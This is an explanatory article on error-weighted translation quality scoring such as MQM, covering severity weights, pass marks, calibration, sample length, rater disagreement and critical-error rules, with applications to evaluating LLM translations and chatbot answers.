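The client decides whether 96.2 is good enough by setting a limit in *acceptable penalty points*, the most points a translation can have per 1,000 words and still pass. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, a client who needs a legal translation accepts 5 points, which puts the pass mark at 99.5. Another client, who wants technical help that users write for each other, accepts 28, for a pass mark of 97.2. The sample, with 38 points, fails both. Smartling's default limit is 20 points, for a pass mark of 98. The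 American Translators Association's certification exam uses points directly, and according to *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, any candidate with more than 18 fails.

To find the limit, the evaluator asks the client how many minor errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. Under the default multipliers, answers of 10 minor errors and 2 major errors both give a limit of 10 points. If the client would accept 10 minor errors but only 1 major error, the default multipliers don't fit that client.

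Past decisions can also guide the choice of scoring scheme. Lommel and colleagues quote an organisation whose evaluators had for years marked errors and separately judged whether each translation was acceptable. They had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The organisation worked out the average number of errors at which evaluators began to reject translations, looked for a scoring scheme that came close to that threshold, and tested it on new work. It also asks evaluators to say whenever the score doesn't match their impression.

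If the only test is a limit on points, a dangerous translation can pass. A 5,000-word text with one critical error and no others gets 5 points per 1,000 words, a score of 99.5, which just meets the limit for the legal translation. Many organisations therefore fail any translation with a critical error, whatever its score. This combines the two methods from section one, a cut-off for critical errors and a weighted sum for everything else. The multiplier of 25 then affects the score of a text with a critical error but not the verdict, because the text would fail whatever the multiplier was.

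*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied both rules to AI translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. One rule rated each translation by its score alone, and the other also failed any translation with a critical error. For one of Galen's works, quality was high under both rules. For the expository passages of another, previously untranslated work, average scores were similar but the translations were less reliable. A good average does little to help a reader who can't check the Greek and is relying on a translation with a critical error.

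Under either rule, whether an error is graded major or critical can determine whether the translation passes. If the evaluator of the 1,000-word sample had graded its critical error as major, the penalty would have been 18 points instead of 38, and the score would have been 98.2. The translation would have passed under Smartling's default limit.

### Moving the pass mark to 85

Raw scores are awkward to read because nearly all of them lie close to 100. The difference between 99.5 and 97.2 looks trivial, but it separates a strict legal standard from a loose one for technical help. In April 2024 the MQM Council published a calibrated scoring model that stretches this narrow range. The client chooses a pass mark that looks natural, such as 85, and the formula maps the acceptable number of penalty points onto it:

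calibrated score = 100 − (points per 1,000 words) × (100 − pass mark) / (acceptable points per 1,000 words)

In Lommel and colleagues' example, the client accepts up to 20 penalty points and wants a pass mark of 85. Each penalty point therefore lowers the calibrated score by 15/20 = 0.75. A text with 15.6 penalty points has a raw score of 98.44 and a calibrated score of 100 − 15.6 × 0.75 = 88.3. Its penalty points are 78% of the client's limit, so it loses 78% of the 15 points between 100 and the pass mark.

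The table applies the same formula and a pass mark of 85 to the 1,000-word sample with and without the critical error.

| Job | Acceptable points per 1,000 words | Raw pass mark | Without the critical error (13 points, raw score 98.7) | With it (38 points, raw score 96.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal translation | 5 | 99.5 | 61 | −14 |
| General example | 20 | 98 | 90.3 | 71.5 |
| Technical help | 28 | 97.2 | 93 | 79.6 |

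Calibration can change a text's score, but it never turns a fail into a pass, because the pass mark moves with the score. The text with 13 penalty points scores 61 as a legal translation and 93 as technical help. A calibrated score measures a text against what its client was prepared to accept, so a company can put all its projects on one scale and see which fall short. It doesn't show which text has fewer errors. When a legal translation and a technical help page both score 85, the help page has 5.6 times as many penalty points.

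If AI developers adopted calibrated scores for factuality, a developer that set its own number of acceptable points could give its model almost any score it liked. Two developers' scores would be comparable only if both used the same number.

### Why one page isn't enough

All these formulas need a sample long enough for its errors to be typical of the whole text. The score of a short sample depends too much on chance. Suppose the limit is 10 points per 1,000 words, a major error counts as 5 points, and a careful translator averages one major error per 1,000 words and makes no other errors. This translator averages half the limit. But a 250-word page is allowed only 2.5 points, so one major error fails it. If errors occur at random, about 22% of this translator's pages will contain at least one major error and fail.

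A careless translator who averages three major errors per 1,000 words has 15 points and ought to fail. But about 47% of that translator's pages contain no errors and get a perfect score. With samples of 5,000 words, the careful translator would fail only about 1% of the time and the careless one would pass about 12% of the time. Lommel and colleagues stress that real errors don't fall at random, since some parts of a text are harder than others and one error can cause another. If the careless translator's errors come in clusters, even more pages will have no errors.

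Factories have the same difficulty when they inspect a few items to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch. They use *statistical quality control*, which calculates the probability of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) and the probability of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). Lommel and colleagues recommend it for any sample of less than about 250 words, unless the sample is the whole text. The MQM Council explains in its announcement on the translation news site Slator that the result is a risk assessment and not a quality rating. Lommel and colleagues list practical methods for translation as future work and mention that one ISO standard for this kind of inspection has 94 pages of tables.

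This is one part of what Lommel and colleagues call a multi-range theory, in which the length of the sample determines the method. Very short samples need statistical quality control. Samples of roughly 500 to 5,000 words suit the linear formula, and longer ones need a curve. They give the lower limit for linear scoring as about 300 words in their text but about 500 in a chart. They also cite an earlier study, by some of the same people, which found that a rating becomes stable only above 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. A 500-word sample may therefore be long enough for the linear formula, but its score is still very uncertain.

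The American Translators Association's exam passages are only about one page long. To compensate, two graders mark each passage, and every candidate translates two different kinds of text. Chatbot answers are often just as short. In OpenAI's test of GPT-5, answers had between six and nine claims on average. A severity-weighted score for a single answer would therefore mean very little, and evaluators would have to pool many answers before comparing models.

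### Seven pages, four errors

Many evaluators find the linear formula too lenient on long texts, because it allows ten times as many errors in ten times as much text. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators would fail a single page for one major mistranslation, but would fail a seven-page text for only three or four.

Lommel and colleagues attribute this to *priming*. A reader who has noticed a few errors becomes more alert to the next ones, and after several pages feels that the text is full of them. When they asked quality managers how many errors they would accept in samples of different lengths, the total rose more and more slowly with length, roughly along a logarithmic curve. Their non-linear scoring model replaces the straight line with such a curve, which each client fits to its own answers.

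The two models can diverge widely on long texts. A logarithmic curve that matches the buyer's remark, failing one page at one error and seven pages at three or four, would fail a 30-page text at five or six errors. The linear formula would fail it only at 30. Because the logarithmic curve allows fewer errors per page as the text gets longer, a translator with a constant error rate, however low, will fail if the sample is long enough. The verdict then depends partly on the sample length the evaluator chooses, which is a good reason to compare translators, or models, only on samples of equal size.

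The surveys behind the curve have a weakness in how they select and instruct respondents. Many quality managers answer by scaling up from the standard sample, which produces a straight line. Lommel and colleagues therefore suggest asking managers who don't know the linear formula well, or telling respondents not to scale up. That instruction pushes the answers away from a straight line, so it isn't surprising that all the surveys show a curve. The buyer's experience is better evidence, because the buyer's evaluators noticed the mismatch during ordinary work.

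The curve describes how readers perceive errors, not how much harm the errors do. Seven wrong doses in a seven-page leaflet are likely to hurt about seven times as many patients as one wrong dose, even if an evaluator had stopped tolerating errors by the fourth. The straight line is therefore the better starting point for a score meant to reflect harm.

### Standards in 2026

The main international standard is ISO 5060, *Translation services — Evaluation of translation output — General guidance* (2024). As in MQM, evaluators classify errors by type and assign penalty points, which determine an error score and a quality rating. The standard covers type weights, severity levels, critical errors, repeated errors, sampling and disputes. It applies to human translation and to edited or unedited machine translation, but addresses only evaluation by people. It offers guidance rather than requirements.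 The 2024 edition was still the latest in July 2026.

MQM still has no formal standard, though the American standards organisation ASTM has been working on one since June 2014. In late 2025, ASTM's *New Practice for Analytic Evaluation of Translation Quality* (2014) was still a draft on its way to the next round of voting. The W3C group's error catalogue isn't an official W3C standard either. ASTM does have a related standard in force, *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), which helps clients and translators agree on a specification but contains no quality metric. J2450 remains available, but in 2016 SAE gave it "stabilized" status, which means that SAE considers it mature and no longer reviews it regularly.

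"MQM score" can refer to many different calculations. Smartling's customers can edit the severity weights and acceptable penalty points in their templates, and each project has its own set of error types. Comparing two MQM scores requires knowing all of these settings, as well as the length of the samples and the rule for critical errors.

ASTM is also drafting a companion standard, *New Practice for Holistic Human and AI-based Quality Evaluation System for Translation*, for evaluators who judge a text as a whole without counting errors. Under the draft, an error-counting metric is well formed if its results match those overall judgements of adequacy and readability. That test can show that a set of weights reproduces careful readers' opinions, but not that a critical error does 25 times the damage of a minor one, because overall judgements don't measure damage.

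## Where do the translation weights come from?

The usual weights of 1, 5 and 25 are based mostly on convention. In 2021, researchers at Google tested the weight of 5 by checking which value ranked translation systems most reliably, and a later study found that a ratio close to 5 also matches annotators' overall scores. Neither study measured how much harm errors cause, and there is even less evidence for the weight of 25 given to critical errors.

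### Five scales for the same six errors

Researchers often call their weights standard but mean different numbers. The grading prompt in *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a system for translating classical languages, lists 1, 5 and 25 as "the standard weights". In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Qian, Orăsan and colleagues attribute 1, 5 and 10 to MQM. Three other papers use the same numbers as Qian and Orăsan: *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023) and *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. In *adaptMLLM* (2023), a study of Irish and Marathi translation, Lankford, Afli and Way give the "default recommended weights" as 1 for a minor error and 10 for a major one.

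One reason for the confusion is that MQM's recommended weights have changed. The Google study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), reports that the MQM standard then recommended 1, 10 and 100. Citations for the weights 1, 5 and 25 also differ. *LQM* credits them to a 2014 paper on MQM, while *MQM-APE* (2024) credits them to Freitag and colleagues, whose scheme had no critical level.

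Large institutions have their own scales. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets multipliers of 50 for minor errors, 150 for major errors and 1,500 for critical errors, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. It divides the penalty by the number of characters in the sample, counting shorter samples as 1,500 characters. At that length, and with a type weight of 1, a minor error takes about 3 points off a mark of 100, a major error takes 10 and a critical error takes all 100. The Directorate-General may well have chosen 1,500 as the multiplier to produce this result, though the document gives no reason for it. In a sample twice as long, the same critical error takes off 50 points.

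*Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, by Prieto Ramos (2023) of the University of Geneva, sets out a four-level scale for LETRINT, a project on legal translation in international institutions. Errors are minor (1 point), significant (2), major (3) or critical (5, or outright disqualification). Two of the paper's examples are factual errors. A wrong year in the first of several mentions of a date is significant, and turning $870,941 of interest into $870.94 million is critical. Unless the evaluator disqualifies the translation, the second error therefore counts two and a half times as much as the first.

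LETRINT's penalty points don't quite fit its quality grades either. In a 1,000-word text, one major error gives 3 points, which is in the "acceptable" range. But a "poor" grade needs at least 7 points, and its description includes texts with one major problem. Prieto Ramos says that users can adapt the penalty values to their purpose.

The table applies five scales to the sample from section three, which had 3 minor errors, 2 major errors and 1 critical error. It converts the Parliament's multipliers so that a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point, and leaves out LETRINT's "significant" level.

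| Scale | Minor | Major | Critical | Total penalty | Share from the critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, current default | 1 | 5 | 25 | 38 | 66% |
| MQM, as Freitag and colleagues reported it in 2021 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 123 | 81% |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 10 | 23 | 43% |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 | 39 | 77% |
| LETRINT | 1 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 36% |

These differences can change which translation scores worse. Suppose one translation has one critical error and another of the same length has three major errors. The first scores worse under the current MQM weights (25 points against 15), the older MQM weights and the Parliament's weights. The second scores worse under weights of 1, 5 and 10 (15 points against 10) and under LETRINT (9 against 5), unless the critical error leads to disqualification.

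### How Google arrived at 5

Freitag and colleagues give the fullest account of how anyone chose a weight. They used news texts from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition. For both English–German and Chinese–English, they took ten sets of translations, including two or three by humans. The English–German texts had 1,418 segments and the Chinese–English texts had 2,000, with one or more sentences in each segment. Three professional translators checked every segment and marked at most five errors in it.

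The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. MQM recommended 10 at the time. They tested each weight by *resampling*, which means drawing many random samples from the same data to see how much a result changes. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking of the systems and the ability to tell them apart. The paper has no figures for this test, so readers can't see how close 4 or 6 came.

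The two aims probably conflict because major errors are rare but informative. In the English–German data, about 12% of errors were major. Suppose a system makes 88 minor errors and 12 major ones, and errors occur at random. Its penalty typically varies from sample to sample by about 10% when a major error counts for 1 point, 13% when it counts for 5 and 17% when it counts for 10. A higher weight makes the score depend on fewer errors, so chance affects it more. But it also widens the gaps between systems, which differed more in major errors than in minor ones. In the Chinese–English data nearly half the errors were major, so the best weight might differ there, but the researchers chose one weight for both.

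The researchers made two exceptions. One is for minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark, which have a weight of only 0.1 because they don't change the meaning and software can easily fix them. Professional translators also tend to disregard such errors when they score a text. This is the only weight that the researchers support with evidence about people's judgements. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat, grandma", still has a weight of 5.

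The other exception is a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors, which gets a weight of 25. This equals five major errors, the worst score any other segment can get, because translators marked at most five errors per segment. With a limit of ten, the same reasoning would have given 50.

Other researchers have reused the 25 in schemes where that reasoning no longer applies. *MQM-APE* uses it as both the weight of one critical error and the maximum penalty for a segment, so a second critical error in the same segment adds no penalty. Lankford and colleagues keep 25 for a garbled sentence but deduct 10 for each major error, so a completely nonsensical sentence loses fewer points than a readable one with three major errors.

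Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because its definition depends on context. A critical error does disproportionate harm in a particular use, and they were rating general news translation with no particular use in mind. They expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective, and the line between major and minor to be easier to draw. This was sensible for their purpose, but the best-documented set of weights therefore lacks the level that refers most directly to damage.

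### A second test, on emotional posts

Qian and colleagues did include critical errors when they tested weights in 2024. They used 5,538 emotional posts from Chinese social media, which Google Translate had put into English. Two professional translators had graded the errors by how much they changed the emotion. A "critical" error made the emotion extremely different or even the opposite.

They drew two random samples of 5,000 posts, scored and ranked the posts in each, and measured how similar the two rankings were. A similarity of 1 meant the rankings were identical, and 0 meant they were unrelated. They did this 1,000 times for each of four sets of weights. The average similarity was 0.27 for weights of 1, 5 and 10, and about 0.05 for each of the other sets (1, 3 and 9; 1, 5 and 15; 1, 5 and 25). They concluded that 1, 5 and 10 was the most stable set.

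This is weak evidence for a critical weight of 10. Even 0.27 is a low similarity, and the test ranked individual posts from one translation system, so it doesn't show which weights rank systems reliably. The size of the difference is also hard to explain. Raising the critical weight from 10 to 15 changes the order of two posts only if one has more critical errors and the other has enough lesser errors to make up for them, so most short posts should stay in the same order. The researchers also don't explain how they matched posts between the two random samples. If they paired them at random, the expected similarity would be zero whatever the weights.

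### Repeatable rankings and real damage

Both tests were meant to find weights that give the same ranking on new data. A repeatable ranking doesn't show that one major error does as much damage as five minor ones. Ranking translation systems by average sentence length might also give very repeatable results and separate the systems clearly, without showing which system is best.

Choosing weights for stability also discourages heavy penalties for rare, serious errors. Model B in section one had 8 wrong dates and 2 wrong drug doses. If the number of each varies at random, its total penalty typically varies by about 32% when a wrong dose costs 1 point and by about 61% when it costs 25. Stability alone would therefore favor a weight of 1, even though a wrong dose is equally dangerous under either weight.

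Still, competition organisers may need repeatability most, because they want to know which system is better and expert ratings are expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, and noisier weights would require more. A system that makes fewer errors than another at every severity level wins under any positive weights. The researchers wrote that the same marked errors could support different scores for different uses, and they didn't claim that their weights measure damage.

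This defence fails when one system makes fewer major errors but more minor ones. Different weights can then reverse the ranking, as they did for Models B and C in section one. Both rankings could be perfectly repeatable, so choosing between them requires knowing how much worse a major error is than a minor one.

### Fitting weights to people's judgements

One way to check the weights is to compare them with people's judgements of whole translations. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked translators and other bilingual speakers to mark minor and major errors in English–German translations and then give each segment an overall score from 0 to 100. Of the weights the researchers tried, 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one made the marked errors match the overall scores best. This is very close to Google's ratio.

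The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators may have been repeating what they learned in a tutorial they had to complete first. The tutorial told them to give a score of 80 to a sentence with one minor error, and scores of 20 and 5 to two sentences with one major error each. A minor error therefore lowered the score by 20 points and a major error by 80 or 95, a ratio of between 4 and 4.75. The study also had no critical level, so it doesn't support a weight of 25. Kocmi and colleagues prefer to rank systems by the overall scores, which requires no weights. In their data, those scores agreed better with an independent expert ranking than the weighted errors did.

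Other researchers have estimated the effects of different types of error instead of severity levels. In *Assessing the Impact of Translation Errors on Machine Translation Quality*, Federico, Negri and colleagues (2014) had three experts rate machine translations from English into Chinese, Arabic and Russian on a five-point scale, while a fourth marked the errors. They used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the ratings. A tenfold increase in word-order errors lowered them by 1.01 points in Chinese but only 0.18 in Russian, where this type of error had the smallest effect. Kirchhoff, Capurro and Turner (2012) inferred preferences from people's choices between English–Spanish translations and found that people disliked word-order errors most. Weights that suit one language may therefore be wrong for another.

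Federico and colleagues also found that the effects of different kinds of error don't simply add up. In Chinese, a tenfold increase in wrong words lowered the rating by 1.27 points, and the same increase in missing words lowered it by 1.76. Together they lowered it by 2.03, one point less than the sum. The MQM formula simply adds the penalties, so it can exaggerate how much worse a translation with several kinds of error seems to a reader.

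Editing time and customer complaints reflect the consequences of an error more directly than ratings do. Federico and colleagues cite earlier studies of how different edits affect the productivity of people who correct machine translations. But neither Google's researchers nor the two institutions mention editing time or complaints as a basis for their severity weights.

A more basic problem with ratings by ordinary readers is that readers can't penalise errors they don't notice. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), people who knew some Spanish noticed harmless errors of fluency but missed errors of meaning, even ones with consequences. Weights fitted to their judgements could penalise an awkward sentence more than a wrong dose in fluent prose.

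## What are the known weaknesses of the translation schemes?

Two trained annotators who check the same translation often mark different words as wrong, and when they mark the same words, they often disagree about the severity. Under the scoring formula, enough trivial errors can outweigh a dangerous one, a fatal error barely lowers the score of a long text, and some versions stop counting after five errors. Most of these weaknesses do little harm in a competition between translation systems, but they matter a great deal when someone has to decide whether a particular text is safe to use.

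### Same translation, different errors

Marking errors in running text is harder than sorting items into categories. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that annotators have to decide both whether there is an error and where it starts and ends. Researchers often use an F1 score to measure how well two sets of marks match, with 1 meaning they are identical and 0 meaning they never overlap. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a score of at most 0.51 between human annotators on data from the 2023 WMT competition.

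Some of this disagreement is harmless. For *LQM*, two people annotated the same 377 translations between English and Arabic dialects. Their marks matched with a score of 0.82 when any overlap counted, but only 0.44 when the boundaries had to be identical. The penalty doesn't depend on how many words an error covers, so starting a mark one word too early doesn't change the score. Boundaries matter when annotators divide the same problem into different numbers of errors. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a translation uses the wrong German verb, which also makes the auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked this one mistake twice, which doubles the penalty under the formula.

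Disagreement about severity affects scores more than disagreement about category. The LQM annotators agreed on the broad category of an error with a kappa of 0.68, but on its severity with a kappa of only 0.43. (Kappa is 0 if people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree.) When every type weight is 1, as in LQM, putting an error in the wrong category does not change its penalty, while moving it up one severity level multiplies the penalty by five.

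Annotators don't reliably agree with themselves either. Kocmi and colleagues asked professionals with MQM experience to annotate the same texts again after two months. Only 29% of their marks overlapped with an earlier one, and 17% overlapped and had the same severity, so severity matched in about 58% of the overlapping marks. Roughly two thirds of the errors were minor, so random grading in those proportions would have matched about 56% of the time. The LQM figure is more encouraging, so training and detailed guidelines may help, but neither result suggests that one person's severity grades are dependable.

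### Strict and lenient raters

Raters also differ in how many errors they penalise. Freitag and colleagues gave each of the six professionals for a language pair about the same amount of work and the same number of segments from every system. The raters' average penalties were within about 20% of the overall mean for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English. In Chinese–English, the strictest rater deducted 79% more points per segment than the most lenient (6.27 against 3.50). The worst machine translation system had only 16% more penalty points than the best. Some of the gap between raters may come from the documents each received, but a system rated only by the strictest person would clearly have been at a disadvantage.

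Kocmi and colleagues found a much larger gap. The original WMT annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment in a set of English–German translations. Other MQM professionals, whom the researchers hired to annotate the same translations, marked 0.53. About a third of the errors were major in both sets of annotations.

Even so, the two groups ranked 95% of the system pairs in the same order. A strict rater is strict with every system, so the strictness largely cancels out if the same people rate all of them, as they did in the study by Freitag and colleagues. This is the best argument for using MQM in competitions.

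The defence doesn't work for a pass mark. The average penalty in Kocmi and colleagues' comparison was 7.1 points per segment from one group and 1.2 from the other, so a translation could pass or fail depending on who marked it. A study of exam grading, *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Nine novices with less than an hour of training graded student translations of a French news story, and their average grades ranged from 4 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 9. The study reports a rater separation reliability of 0.97. This statistic measures how reliably the raters differ from each other, so a high value indicates disagreement, and 0 would mean that the raters were interchangeable.

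Most of the novices kept to their own level of strictness, so statistical software could estimate that level and correct their grades, provided that two people graded each translation. The novices' average grade for one translation, 61.6%, was also close to the 62.6% average of two certified translators. But those two translators gave it 66.9% and 58.3%, and they did not always find the same types of error. Correcting for strictness can make the total grades comparable, but it can't determine which errors a translation actually contains.

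### Checking the marks a second time

One remedy is *re-annotation*, in which someone reviews a finished set of error marks and can delete, change or add marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google in *MQM Re-Annotation*, using news translations from the 2023 competition. Professional translators reviewed their own marks, another person's or an automatic system's, without knowing whose they were. The table gives the results for Chinese–English and English–German, as percentages of the number of errors marked in the first pass.

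| What the reviewer did | Own marks | Another person's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the error unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed it | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted it | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Added new errors | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

Annotators who reviewed their own work added three or four error marks for every one they deleted. Much of the disagreement in the first pass therefore seems to come from annotators missing errors they would accept if someone pointed them out. Such oversights are easier to fix than real differences of opinion.

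Reviewers might also keep marks out of deference. To test this, the researchers added false major errors to random stretches of one or two words that no annotator had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One English–German reviewer kept 79%, but most reviewers kept far fewer. Deference therefore can't explain most of the kept marks, although an organisation that uses re-annotation would benefit from planting a few false errors to check its own reviewers.

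The second pass improved agreement slightly. Riley and colleagues measured agreement with a version of F1 that gives half credit when two people mark the same text with different severities. Between separate groups of annotators, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.37 in Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 in English–German. Some of the gain may come from both groups marking more text, which makes overlap more likely. Having a second person check every text also roughly doubles the work.

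Annotators took 2 to 12% less time when they started from automatic marks than when they started from nothing, and their results agreed better with the re-annotated human marks. But if the model grader is biased, reviewers who tend to accept the marks on the screen would pass on some of that bias. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) gave GPT-4o translations in which the errors were already marked and asked it to label them, using a common grading prompt called GEMBA-MQM. The test set was balanced between minor and major errors, but the model labeled 64% major and only 19% minor.

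### Major or critical?

Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez dropped the critical severity level in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (November 2026). They evaluated AI translations of Soviet comedies, particularly lines that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. In fluent translations of this material, they "found no meaningful distinction between critical and major errors". Freitag and colleagues had left out the critical level for a similar reason when they rated general news.

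Neither case is a fair test of the critical level, which is meant for errors that make a text unfit for its purpose or put someone at risk. The level needs a text with a known use and real stakes, and news and comedy translations lack both. A subtitle error in a comedy can at most ruin a joke, so "critical" adds little to "major". In a centrifuge manual, the distinction between a confusing sentence and a load limit in the wrong unit is much clearer.

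Even when the stakes are known, some errors are hard to grade, and the choice of grade can change the penalty from 5 points to 25. A *severity decision tree* is meant to settle these cases by replacing one broad judgement with a series of short questions. The first might be whether the error changes the meaning, and the next whether a reader could act on the wrong meaning. Each path ends in a fixed grade. J2450's rule that a doubtful error counts as serious is a very simple version of this.

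*Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) presents decision trees for error type and severity, developed at the translation company Unbabel. The work began with customer-service emails in Japanese, Korean and two forms of Chinese, in which experienced annotators had already marked the errors. An expert reviewed the marks and judged the type wrong for 36% of the errors, the severity wrong for 24% and the boundaries wrong for 13%. Lommel and colleagues had named the same three points in 2014 as the main sources of disagreement. Severity was the biggest problem in Traditional Chinese, where the expert disagreed with 44% of the grades.

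The researchers then interviewed annotators about their difficulties and wrote new guidelines that included the decision trees, a section on tricky cases and extra error types for Asian languages. In each language, two annotators marked the same customer-service chats under the old and new schemes. Average agreement (kappa) rose only in Simplified Chinese.

| Language | Old scheme | New scheme with decision trees |
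|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Korean | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.19 | 0.19 |

These results don't show that severity trees fail, because the error types changed at the same time and the researchers don't report agreement on severity separately. The Japanese sample was also small, with about 1,100 words and 37 to 56 marked errors per annotator. In Korean, one annotator marked 713 errors under the new scheme and the other marked 159, partly because they treated spacing and formatting problems differently. A severity tree can't resolve disagreement about which errors to mark. A proper test would keep the error types the same and give the severity tree to only half the annotators.

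### Twenty-six commas and a wrong dose

The formula treats errors of different severity as interchangeable at a fixed rate. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, one critical error counts the same as 25 minor ones. Suppose a company orders two translations of a 1,000-word medicine leaflet. The first has 26 misplaced commas, none of which affects the meaning. The second has only one error, but it gives the dose as 50 milligrams instead of 5. The first gets 26 penalty points and a score of 97.4, while the second gets 25 points and a score of 97.5, so the formula ranks the translation with the tenfold overdose higher.

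A higher weight doesn't solve the problem. If a critical error carries a 100-point penalty, the dangerous leaflet still scores better than one with 101 misplaced commas at one point each. Enough minor errors can outweigh a critical error at any finite weight, and longer texts have room for more of them. Google's low weight of 0.1 for minor punctuation errors avoids this case, but 26 awkward phrases would produce the same result.

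Adding points makes sense for some purposes. If the score is meant to predict editing time, 26 misplaced commas may well take longer to fix than one wrong digit. Many small errors can also make a text tiring to read and lead people to distrust it. But the sum is a poor measure of danger, because no number of misplaced commas is as dangerous as one error that could poison a patient.

The usual fix is the automatic failure rule described in section three, under which any critical error fails the whole translation. This is the same as giving critical errors infinite weight, so no number of comma errors can outweigh a wrong dose. But a text with one critical error and a text with ten both fail, so the verdict doesn't show which is worse.

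Automatic failure also depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose a translator averages one critical error per 10,000 words and the errors occur at random. About 10% of this translator's 1,000-word leaflets would fail, but so would more than 99% of 50,000-word manuals. Applied to a language model's answers to thousands of questions, the rule would fail every model. Evaluators would have to apply it to each answer and report the share that fail. This would be a severity cut-off, like OpenAI's rate of answers with a major error.

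### Hiding an error in a longer text

Dividing by length lets harmless text dilute a fatal error, much as trivial claims diluted Model B's wrong doses in section one. A 250-word dosage sheet with one critical error scores 90. Adding 2,250 words of correctly translated legal notices raises the score to 99.

Google's scheme adds up the points in each segment without dividing by the segment's length, but this has drawbacks too. Kocmi and colleagues object that if a source passage and its translation appear twice, the penalty doubles from, say, 10 to 20 points, although the quality is the same. Longer segments therefore tend to look worse, which is a particular problem when segments range from one sentence to a whole paragraph.

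Their data suggest that readers care more about the number of errors than about their density. The number of major errors in a segment correlated at −0.52 with the overall score annotators gave it, but the number divided by length correlated at only −0.37. Counts also correlated more strongly than densities for minor errors and missing text. In passages of this size, people don't seem to judge a serious error less harshly when there is more correct text around it.

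Zamaraeva and colleagues avoided dilution by scoring only the passages that mattered most. They took the 71 most popular lines from an old online poll in which hundreds of people had named their favourite lines from five films. One of the researchers then ranked several ways of getting GPT-6 Sol to translate the films. A model grader that read the whole translation produced rankings that were unrelated or slightly opposed to the researcher's, with an average correlation of −0.21. The correlation rose to 0.80 when a grader scored only the popular lines.

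Dilution is probably only part of the reason. Unlike the first grader, the second also received a human-approved explanation of each joke and a reference translation. Three automatic metrics without these aids did badly on the whole text and no better on the famous lines alone. Removing the harmless text isn't enough if the grader doesn't know what the remaining passage is meant to do.

The approach also requires someone to know in advance which passages matter. For the films, fans had already voted on these passages. For a medicine leaflet, a pharmacist could mark the doses, warnings and interactions before anyone evaluates the translation. This is harder for a chatbot, because nobody knows beforehand which claims its answer will contain.

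### After the fifth error

Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that their limit of five marked errors per segment gives a segment with 12 major errors the same 25 points as one with 5. A segment too garbled to analyse also gets 25.

The limit was meant to reduce the influence of long segments. It also saves annotators from listing every error in an unintelligible translation, and it stops a few very bad sentences from dominating a system's average. These are advantages when ranking systems.

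But the limit applies to the sentences where machines may do worst. In English–German, the machine systems had on average 28 times as many penalty points for garbled segments as the human translators did, compared with 2.9 times as many for all errors combined. About one in 300 machine-translated segments was garbled, and these contributed only about 3% of the machines' penalty points. They would probably have contributed more without the limit, but we don't know how much more because annotators didn't count the errors in them.

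Someone choosing a system for routine news may not care about one sentence in 300, but someone translating emergency instructions should. An average score with a limit shows very little about how bad the worst sentences are. Publishing the number of segments that reached the limit, next to the average, would fix part of this with almost no extra work. A limit of five errors would be harder to defend for long chatbot answers, because an answer with fifteen serious errors would get the same score as one with five.

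### Letting the annotator give the score

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA), the method behind Kocmi and colleagues' 2024 study in section four, avoids several of these problems by having the annotator set the overall score directly, so it needs no weights, error limit or division by length. The annotator first marks the minor and major errors, without naming their types, and then sets the score on a slider. The slider is labeled at 0 (nearly all the information is lost), 33 (some of the meaning survives), 66 (most of the meaning survives) and 100 (the translation is perfect). Marking the errors first makes the annotator look closely before giving a score.

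The researchers tested ESA on 12 machine translation systems and one human translation, using WMT's own MQM ratings as the standard. The annotators' overall scores put 74 of the 78 possible pairs in the same order as the standard. Scores calculated only from the same annotators' marks, with weights of 1 and 5, matched the standard on 70 pairs. ESA was also faster, typically taking 34 seconds per segment compared with 49 for MQM.

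Four pairs out of 78 is a small advantage, and it may come more from missed errors than from the weights. One group of ESA annotators marked only 0.45 errors per segment. For individual segments, their overall scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the WMT ratings, compared with 0.17 for the scores calculated from the marked errors. A second group marked 1.00 error per segment, and the two correlations were nearly equal (0.25 and 0.24). The formula seems to work almost as well as direct judgement when annotators mark errors thoroughly.

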